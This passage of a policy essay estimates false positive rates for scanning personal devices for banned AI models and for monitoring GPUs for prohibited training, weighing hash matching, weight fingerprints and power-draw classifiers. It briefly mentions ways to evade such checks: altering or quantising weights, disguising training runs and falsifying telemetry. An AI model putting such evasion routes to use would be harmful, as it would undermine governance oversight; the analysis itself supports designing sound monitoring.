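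Britain has gone furthest, but only for a narrow class of model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a program made or adapted to create CSAM. The section did not take effect when the Act became law. The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it holds CSAM. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the device scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for images that police already know. Adding the hashes of known CSAM generators to the scan would be a small technical step, but the factsheet doesn't propose it.

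### Exact copies of a listed file

Suppose governments banned one model file and made every computer search its own disk for it. A billion computers hold 500,000 files each, or 500 trillion in all, and 10,000 of the computers hold one copy each of the banned file. These numbers are invented. The base rate is one banned file in 50 billion, and the table assumes that the scanner finds every copy.

| False positive rate per file | False flags | True flags | Precision |
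|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 500 million | 10,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 500,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 500 | 10,000 | 95% |

Even if a detector actually achieved the error rate long claimed for PhotoDNA, one in 50 billion, about half of the files it flagged would be false positives, because a disk holds far more files than the number of photos most people send.

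A cryptographic hash produces far fewer false matches than any row of the table, so the false flags would come from mistakes in the list. A model usually arrives as a folder that contains the weights, a licence and a tokenizer, the file the model uses to split text into pieces. Other models often reuse the tokenizer. If an official listed every file in the folder, the scanner would flag people who have only a lawful model that uses the same tokenizer. If 1% of the billion computers held the tokenizer file, the scanner would raise 10 million false flags, even though every hash comparison was correct.

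This mistake is fairly easy to prevent. Most files on a computer come from software companies and exist in identical copies on millions of machines, so the list's operator could check the list against common software before scanning began. Nobody can do that with private photos. Widely copied files also make the table's averages misleading, since a false match on one of them flags millions of people at once, while a false match on a rare file flags almost nobody.

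The scanner could also skip small files, because weights are large. If only 50 files on each computer were big enough to check, the base rate among scanned files would rise to one in 5 million. A detector that wrongly flagged one file in a billion would then raise 50 false flags instead of 500,000, and its precision would be 99.5%. This would improve precision much as scanning only suspects would, but every computer would still search its owner's disk.

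The main weakness of an exact hash is recall, because it misses any altered copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and passed into other products, which makes its descendants hard to trace. People also alter models without trying to hide them. To run a large model on a home computer, they commonly use a quantised copy, which stores each number less precisely and so has a different hash. If 8,000 of the 10,000 owners had an unlisted quantised copy, the scanner would find only 2,000.

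### Relatives of a listed model

To find altered copies, the scanner would have to measure how similar two models are. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, do this from the weights alone. From each layer of a model they take one table of weights and calculate how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. They scale these strengths so that they add up to 1, call them p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

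f = e^(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

The result is roughly the number of directions that matter. It is 1 if a single direction has all the strength, and 64 if 64 directions share it equally. The software then averages the results within eight consecutive groups of layers covering the whole model, giving eight numbers per model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers, so it lies between 0 and 1.

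On a first set of 29 pairs, all 15 related pairs, including quantised and trimmed copies, scored above 0.91, and all 14 unrelated pairs scored below 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 caught 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones, a false positive rate of 4.4%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be between about 1% and 11%. Other clear separations on small sets deserve the same caution. For example, *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families, using a method that has to run the model.

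The effect a 4.4% rate would have on people's computers depends on how many of them hold a model, and there seems to be no reliable count. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Scher and colleagues mention that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025, but many of them may never have downloaded a model, and people also get models elsewhere.

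Suppose the billion computers hold 10 million lawful model files and 10,000 altered copies of the banned model. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 4.4%, the scanner raises 9,000 true flags and about 440,000 false ones, a precision of 2%. That is no better than the detector that checked all 500 trillion files and made one error in a billion. Scanning only model files excludes nearly all the innocent items, but the similarity test's much higher error rate cancels the benefit.

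A longer list of banned models produces more false positives, because the scanner compares each file with every model on the list. With 20 models and independent errors, about 60% of lawful files would match at least one of them.

An operator could avoid many of these errors by checking popular models beforehand and putting the hashes of the lawful ones on a second list, of files to ignore. If 95% of the 10 million lawful files were unaltered copies of models on that list, about 22,000 false flags would remain and precision would rise to 29%. Those false flags would fall on people who had lawfully adapted a model themselves, such as students, researchers and small companies, whose files nobody could clear in advance.

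It is also unclear which models should count as related to a prohibited one. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models. They found that earlier tests on weights recognise two models built from the same base, but often can't distinguish models of different sizes in one company's series from unrelated models. Their own measure can, because models in a series share a pattern even if neither derives from the other. If a ban covered one model and its altered copies, a smaller model in the same series would be lawful but would still score higher than an unrelated model. In their tests, models from the same series scored clearly below altered copies, so a well-chosen threshold could separate the two groups. If the threshold were lowered to catch heavily altered copies, the scanner would start to flag lawful models from the same series.

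A lower similarity threshold would help scanners recognise modified copies of prohibited models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that similarity measured on the weights fell clearly for some models after further training. One such measure almost entirely failed to recognise models after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Deliberate changes could also lower a model's score, with some loss of quality, according to He and colleagues. However, *FNF* (2026) reports that a common similarity measure gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models.

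*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether two models are related by comparing their outputs instead of their weights. The test gives both models the same random beginnings of sentences and counts how often they choose the same next word or part of a word. It repeats this with several unrelated models, and calls the first pair related only if they agree significantly more often than all of those. On more than 600 models, the paper reports 90 to 95% precision and 80 to 90% recall.

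As with Thorn's classifier for abuse images, that precision can't be carried over to people's computers. A precision of 90% and a recall of 80% would mean a false positive rate of about 9% if half of the pairs in a test were related, but about 0.09% if only one pair in 100 were. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data can resemble each other without being related, and that a wrong verdict has consequences, such as a lawsuit. A scanner using this method would have to run every model on its owner's computer, which takes far longer than reading a file.

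These error rates are much easier to measure than those for abuse images, because researchers can lawfully collect models. If a matching method made no false matches among 3 billion pairs of unrelated models, its error rate would probably be below one in a billion, and about 77,500 models would provide that many pairs. That estimate would be somewhat optimistic, because models from the same family tend to produce the same errors. Still, 90 pairs is a very small test, given that models are free to download.

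### Any model above a capability limit

A government might instead want to ban every model that can do something dangerous, whoever made it. As an example of why, the House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered that model too dangerous for general release.

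A list of prohibited models can't include ones that nobody has found yet, so the scanner would have to estimate those models' capability from their files. It can read a model's size, but not how much computation went into training it. Training computation is itself only a stand-in for capability, which Scher and colleagues chose because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

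Training computation also becomes a worse stand-in for capability over time. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained two years from now with about 10^23 FLOP would match one trained with 10^24 today. A fixed limit would miss the new model while still flagging older ones that had become unremarkable.

Testing the model by running it is more direct, but the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A model may refuse a dangerous request but comply after further training, and the committee says that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars. A quick test would therefore pass some models that a determined person could make dangerous. Testers would also disagree about models close to the limit, as people reviewing pictures might disagree about whether someone is 17 or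 19.

Even with a fairly good test, most flags would be false. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million model files were above the limit, and the test caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 100,000 false flags and 1,000 true ones, so about one flag in 101 would be correct.

As with new abuse material, recall would be harder to measure than the false positive rate, because any test set would lack the models people had hidden from the authorities. An agency could train its own dangerous models to test the scanner, though nobody could create abuse images for that purpose. But a scanner that caught the agency's models could still miss models built in other ways.

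### Correct matches without an offence

Even a perfect detector of prohibited weights would flag people who had broken no law, probably many more than with abuse images. The five outcomes that separate detector errors from lawful or unusable reports apply here too.

Some people would be allowed to hold a banned model. The British Act gives defences to people who act to prevent or investigate crime, to the intelligence services and to the regulator Ofcom. According to the factsheet, ministers can also authorise organisations to hold CSAM generators for testing. A treaty that banned powerful models would need similar exceptions for safety researchers. A licensed copy would be identical to an illegal one, so no detector could tell them apart. The scanner would need a register of licence holders, which would be sensitive because it would show where the dangerous models are.

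Others would have the model without knowing it. The committee points out that products can contain a descendant of a Chinese model without disclosing it. Suppose 10,000 people had sought out a banned model, and a photo-editing program with 5 million other users also contained it. A perfect scanner would flag all 5.01 million people, and only one in 501 would have chosen to have the file. The British offence has defences for people who did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it, and for people who were sent something unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. But the accused has to prove these defences, possibly after a search.

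Forgotten downloads are a harder problem. If the possession ban in Miotti's draft took effect, people who had lawfully downloaded one of the 50 to 100 large models would be in breach until they deleted it, and many would have a forgotten copy on an old disk. The scanner would identify these files correctly, and at first they might well outnumber copies acquired in violation of the ban.

A scan for prohibited models could be more lenient than a scan for abuse images. The program could warn the owner, wait a month and report only files that were still there. A warning about CSAM would let an offender destroy evidence of a crime against a child, whereas deleting a banned model mostly achieves the law's purpose. Someone determined to keep the model could move it to another disk, so the warning would mainly spare people who had forgotten they had it or didn't know it was banned.

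Differences in the law, both between countries and within a single Act, would add more correct but useless flags. Under a bill like Hawley's, a European visitor with a Chinese model on a laptop could be illegally importing something that is lawful at home. The British Act makes it an offence to possess a CSAM generator, but its section on *Purported intimate image generators*, tools for making fake intimate pictures, makes it an offence only to make or supply them. A scanner that correctly identified such a tool on a private computer would be flagging a file that the owner was allowed to keep.

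### What a reviewer could check

Possessing abuse images is illegal for almost everyone, so a correct match with a known image is already strong evidence of a crime, except in cases like teenagers' own pictures or hijacked accounts. Most model files, by contrast, are lawful, and correctly identifying one as a relative of a prohibited model shows only where the file came from. Someone must then find out whether the owner had a licence or knew what it was.

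Human review would also catch fewer errors than it does in photo scanning. Someone who opens a flagged photo of a family at the beach can see in seconds that the software was wrong. A weight file contains billions of numbers that look much the same whether or not the model is banned. Scher and colleagues call the inner workings of such models "effectively opaque to human observers". A reviewer would have to check a flag by running tests on the model, probably much like the ones that raised it, and these could repeat the mistake.

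At ten seconds each, one person could look through 440,000 beach photos in under a year. If an expert needed two hours for each flagged model, the same number of models would take 500 experts about a year to review. The operator would be tempted to skip the review and ask owners to prove where their models came from, which would be hard for a hobbyist who had kept no records.

Reviewing weights would intrude less on people's private lives than reviewing photos, since most models contain nothing personal. This is less true of models that people have trained on their own messages or medical records, which a list of popular lawful models could never clear. If the match is exact, nobody would need to look at the file, because the hash already identifies it.

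A device scan for models would be most accurate in enforcing the British offence, because almost nobody may lawfully have a CSAM generator and some generators are already known. The factsheet mentions a web page with links to models that imitate 128 named victims. If police listed the hashes of such files and border officers searched only suspects' devices, the base rate would be high and accidental matches would be practically impossible. In trials of the present image scan, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% produced useful intelligence, although only a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The scan for models would still miss a generator that its owner had modified after downloading it.

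## Monitoring devices for AI training

A single scan can find a banned model file because the file stays on a disk until someone deletes it. A monitor can catch training only while it is happening, so the monitor has to test every device repeatedly, and each test is another chance to make a mistake.

### Thousands of tests per device

A monitor that tests a device once an hour tests it 8,760 times a year. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of flagging an innocent device, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.999999^8,760, or about 0.87%. Among a billion innocent devices, about 8.7 million would be flagged at least once a year.

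| Error rate per hourly test | Innocent devices flagged within a year | Number in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.98% | nearly all |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.4% | 84 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.87% | 8.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0009% | 8,760 |

If 1,000 of the billion devices were taking part in prohibited training and the monitor caught them all, only about one in 8,700 flagged devices would be a true positive at the one-in-a-million error rate. Testing more often would catch shorter training runs, but it would also flag more innocent people. Testing every 30 seconds would mean more than a million tests a year, and the same error rate would then flag about 65% of innocent devices.

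The operator could wait for several flags in a row, much as Apple planned to wait for about 30 matching photos. If the errors are independent, this greatly reduces false alarms. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, nearly every innocent device would be falsely flagged at least once in a year, but only about 8,700 in a billion would be flagged three hours in a row.

The rule of three fails when the cause of the error persists. Suppose 1% of owners play a certain game for three hours every evening, and the monitor always mistakes that game for training but makes no other errors. Its error rate, averaged over all devices and hours, is 1 in 800. If the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 17,000 devices a year. Because one game causes them all, the rule flags all 10 million players on the first evening. Requiring four flags would clear the players, but it would miss any training run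 shorter than four hours, and it would still flag someone whose computer renders an animation overnight if the monitor mistook rendering for training.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a better rule than counting flags. The software scores five-minute stretches of simulated power readings and compares each score with those of 5,000 stretches without large-scale training. If a share p of those scored at least as high, the stretch gets the value 1/(2√p), which is below 1 for most ordinary stretches and large for suspicious ones. The software multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A theorem limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the software raised three false alarms.

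For a billion devices, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would still allow a million false flags, though over the whole life of the scheme rather than every year. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million would cut that to 1,000 false flags. The software would then need at least four suspicious stretches instead of two, or 20 minutes instead of 10, which is a small increase. But the theorem assumes that the stretches are independent, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that a background load lasting for weeks could violate that assumption in a real facility. Evening gaming would also violate it on a home computer.

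### Ordinary work that looks like training

Training repeats the same cycle for hours or weeks. The chip runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how to change the weights and then changes them. Many other programs also keep a graphics processor busy in a regular pattern.

Running a finished model is the activity most similar to training one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 set-ups that involved no training, such as recognising images or reading a prompt, on one data-centre chip. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. That ratio alone would therefore be a poor test, and could easily flag someone running a chatbot on their own computer by mistake.

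Kimpson and colleagues also list repetitive scientific code and bulk jobs that run a model over many documents as possible false positives. On the one graphics card they measured, the card's own power management produced a regular pulse roughly every two to three seconds whenever the load varied. Rendering and cryptocurrency mining can also run at full load all night.

A monitor can also correctly detect training and still flag someone who has done nothing wrong. Students train small image classifiers for coursework, hobbyists fine-tune downloaded models (train them a little further on their own data), and some phone keyboards learn their owner's vocabulary on the phone itself. Rahman and Tajdari's software is meant to flag genuine training, and their examples of it include a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures that is popular in teaching.

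Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. A single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025, would take about 117 days at full speed to reach that limit, and a gaming card would probably take years. Nearly all training on home computers would therefore be legal, so a monitor would have to estimate the size of a run as well as detect it. If 5 million of the billion devices did some lawful training in a year and 1,000 took part in a prohibited run, a monitor that detected training perfectly but couldn't measure its size would flag 5,001 devices for every one involved in an offence.

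### Error rates in the laboratory

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari found no published false positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Several experiments have since measured error rates, but only on a few machines.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings from Nvidia's own software once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. At that rate, an innocent device tested hourly would get about 268 false flags a year. Even if the errors were independent, 22% of innocent devices would have three false flags in a row during the year. Requiring five in a row would reduce this to about 230,000 devices in a billion.

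This somewhat overstates the classifier's false positives, because nearly half of the training runs in the experiment were deliberately disguised, and a classifier that has to catch disguised training will wrongly flag more of everything else. On undisguised work, a version trained on data from all nine types of graphics processor made no mistakes. But the whole experiment contained only 537 runs without training, and no errors in 537 runs would show only that the error rate is probably below one in 180. One error every 180 hours would still mean about 49 false flags a year. Cutting each run into many windows doesn't help much, since windows from the same run resemble each other.

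Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip, to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe, but with software that learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It tests five-second windows and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong.

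| Study | Hardware | Lawful work tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia processors, three of them consumer models | Running AI models, scientific computing, mining, rendering, video, idling | 3.06% of 30-second windows wrongly flagged |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Running 17 language models, and 25 non-AI workloads | 3% of recordings put in the wrong class |
| Kimpson | One H200 | Running one small model, idling | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
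| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Running AI models, with small training jobs in the background | Three false alarms in 2,000 days |

The chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours monitored, and the only alarm came while it was idle. If that rate held, a computer that idled all year would raise about 1,000 alarms. The half hour of busy time without an alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour during busy periods.

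None of these figures is an error rate for the population. The workloads Rahman and Tajdari name don't include games, which are probably the most common heavy use of a home graphics card. Nobody has tested thousands of ordinary computers with old drivers, unusual programs and owners who do several things at once.

Kimpson's experiments show that the results transfer poorly even between recordings on similar hardware. His software, trained on a few minutes of one recording, flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. He also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. The one trained to detect disguised training flagged every window in which his chip was processing prompts, while the other flagged 2.4% of them. When he left idling off the list of permitted work, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

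That last failure would be very common on personal devices. A data-centre operator can declare what its chips will do, but nobody could list everything that a billion people may lawfully do with their computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposed this kind of check, says the classifier generally needs an update whenever a new type of work with its own signature appears. On home computers, every new game could require an update.

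### Data centres

Large training runs use thousands of specialised chips, so there are far fewer places to check than there are personal devices. Suppose 1,000 facilities have enough chips, five of them are breaking the rules, and a monitor tests each facility every hour with an error rate of one in a million. In a year it would raise about nine false alarms and catch the five offenders, and inspectors could visit all 14 sites. The same monitor on a billion personal devices would flag 8.7 million innocent owners a year.

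Even across only 1,000 facilities, Rahman and Tajdari's false positive rate of 3.06% would produce some 268,000 false alarms a year. Data centres too would therefore need a rule requiring evidence to accumulate before anyone acts on it.

Training is also easier to recognise from a whole facility's power draw than from a single card's. When many chips work on one model, they pause together to exchange results, and the simulated facility's power drops by about 30% each time. On a single card, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

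An inspector can also follow up on an alarm. Scher and colleagues would ban more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities, and would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself establish a violation. The operator can explain and produce records, whereas a family whose computer set off an alarm last month probably has none.

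*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early proposal for inspecting the chips used to train AI. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, companies would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against those records. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. The proposal excluded personal devices because Shavit considered policing people's own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and accepted that training runs small enough for unmonitored chips would escape detection.

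Later proposals still focus on data centres but rely on more than one kind of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, and one of its methods is to re-run part of an operator's declared work. Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as a test of another layer, monitoring built into the chips. It works only if operators can't falsify the readings, which would require tamper-resistant hardware. The owner of a home computer could falsify the readings because they control the software that reports them.

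The newest proposals start from company records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each job with its user, chip type and hours. They estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is presumably the error in reported computing use, so it can't be compared with a false positive rate. An auditor who finds a discrepancy can ask the company about it without accusing anyone of a crime.

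### If small machines start to matter

The case for monitoring only data centres depends on dangerous training continuing to need a lot of computation. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. That is the level at which training would start to need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

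Developers might also split a training run across many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that many small sites together could exceed existing compute thresholds, and recommends chip tracking and whistleblower programmes in response. If developers rent these sites from cloud companies, the companies can look for signs of a split run, and Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, think they could probably detect one. Home computers have no such intermediary, and how much they could contribute is unknown. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says researchers still need to estimate how much computing power people could pool from consumer graphics cards.

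If home computers did matter, the base rate would rise, but probably not enough to make most flags correct. Suppose 100,000 of the billion devices joined a prohibited run and the monitor caught them all. With hourly tests over a year and an error rate of one in a million per test, about one in 88 flagged devices would be flagged correctly. Half of the flags would be correct only if 8.7 million owners took part.

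The errors would also become harder to avoid. Each home computer's small share of the run might look just like a lawful fine-tune. Telling them apart would require monitoring the computer's network traffic too, to see whom it was exchanging results with. If lawmakers lowered the limit to keep up with cheaper training, students and hobbyists would come closer to it. Cheaper training is a good reason to expect that monitoring data centres will miss more over time, but it doesn't make monitoring personal devices more accurate.

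### What a regulator would have to publish first

A regulator that still wanted to monitor personal devices would need a test set drawn from ordinary households, including games, video editing, locally run chatbots and coursework. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) said that researchers still had to build a dataset of permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have since released their recordings, but all of them come from one model of data-centre chip. Publishing the whole test set could help people disguise training, so the regulator might withhold part of it and let an independent body run the tests.

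The error rate should be measured per device per year, because a rate per test doesn't show how often each device is tested. It should count falsely flagged devices instead of flags, since a persistent cause can produce the same error on the same computer every evening. If 3,000 randomly chosen innocent devices went a year without a false flag, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000 per year. Among a billion devices, that could still mean up to a million falsely flagged each year. To show a rate below one in a million, the regulator would need about 3 million devices with no false flags. The regulator should also report separate rates for groups such as gamers and students, because a game that sets off the alarm every time might barely change the average over all owners.

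The regulator's review capacity limits the false positive rate it can handle. If a review takes an hour, 100 reviewers can check about 176,000 flags a year. With a billion devices tested hourly, the false positive rate would have to be below one in 50 million per test, even if reviewers spent no time on real cases. At one in a million, the regulator would need about 5,000 reviewers.

Appeals would be harder than for a photo or a model file, because nothing is left to inspect once the program has closed. *Technical Options* notes that a wrongly flagged developer may not want to reveal the real work, and suggests letting the developer show that a different, permitted job sets off the same alarm. A home user could do something similar by running the game again for a reviewer. This would require the monitor to save the readings that caused the flag and give the owner a copy. Those readings would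 also show when someone was at home and using the computer, so the regulator would need to say who could see them, and to delete them once it had cleared the owner.
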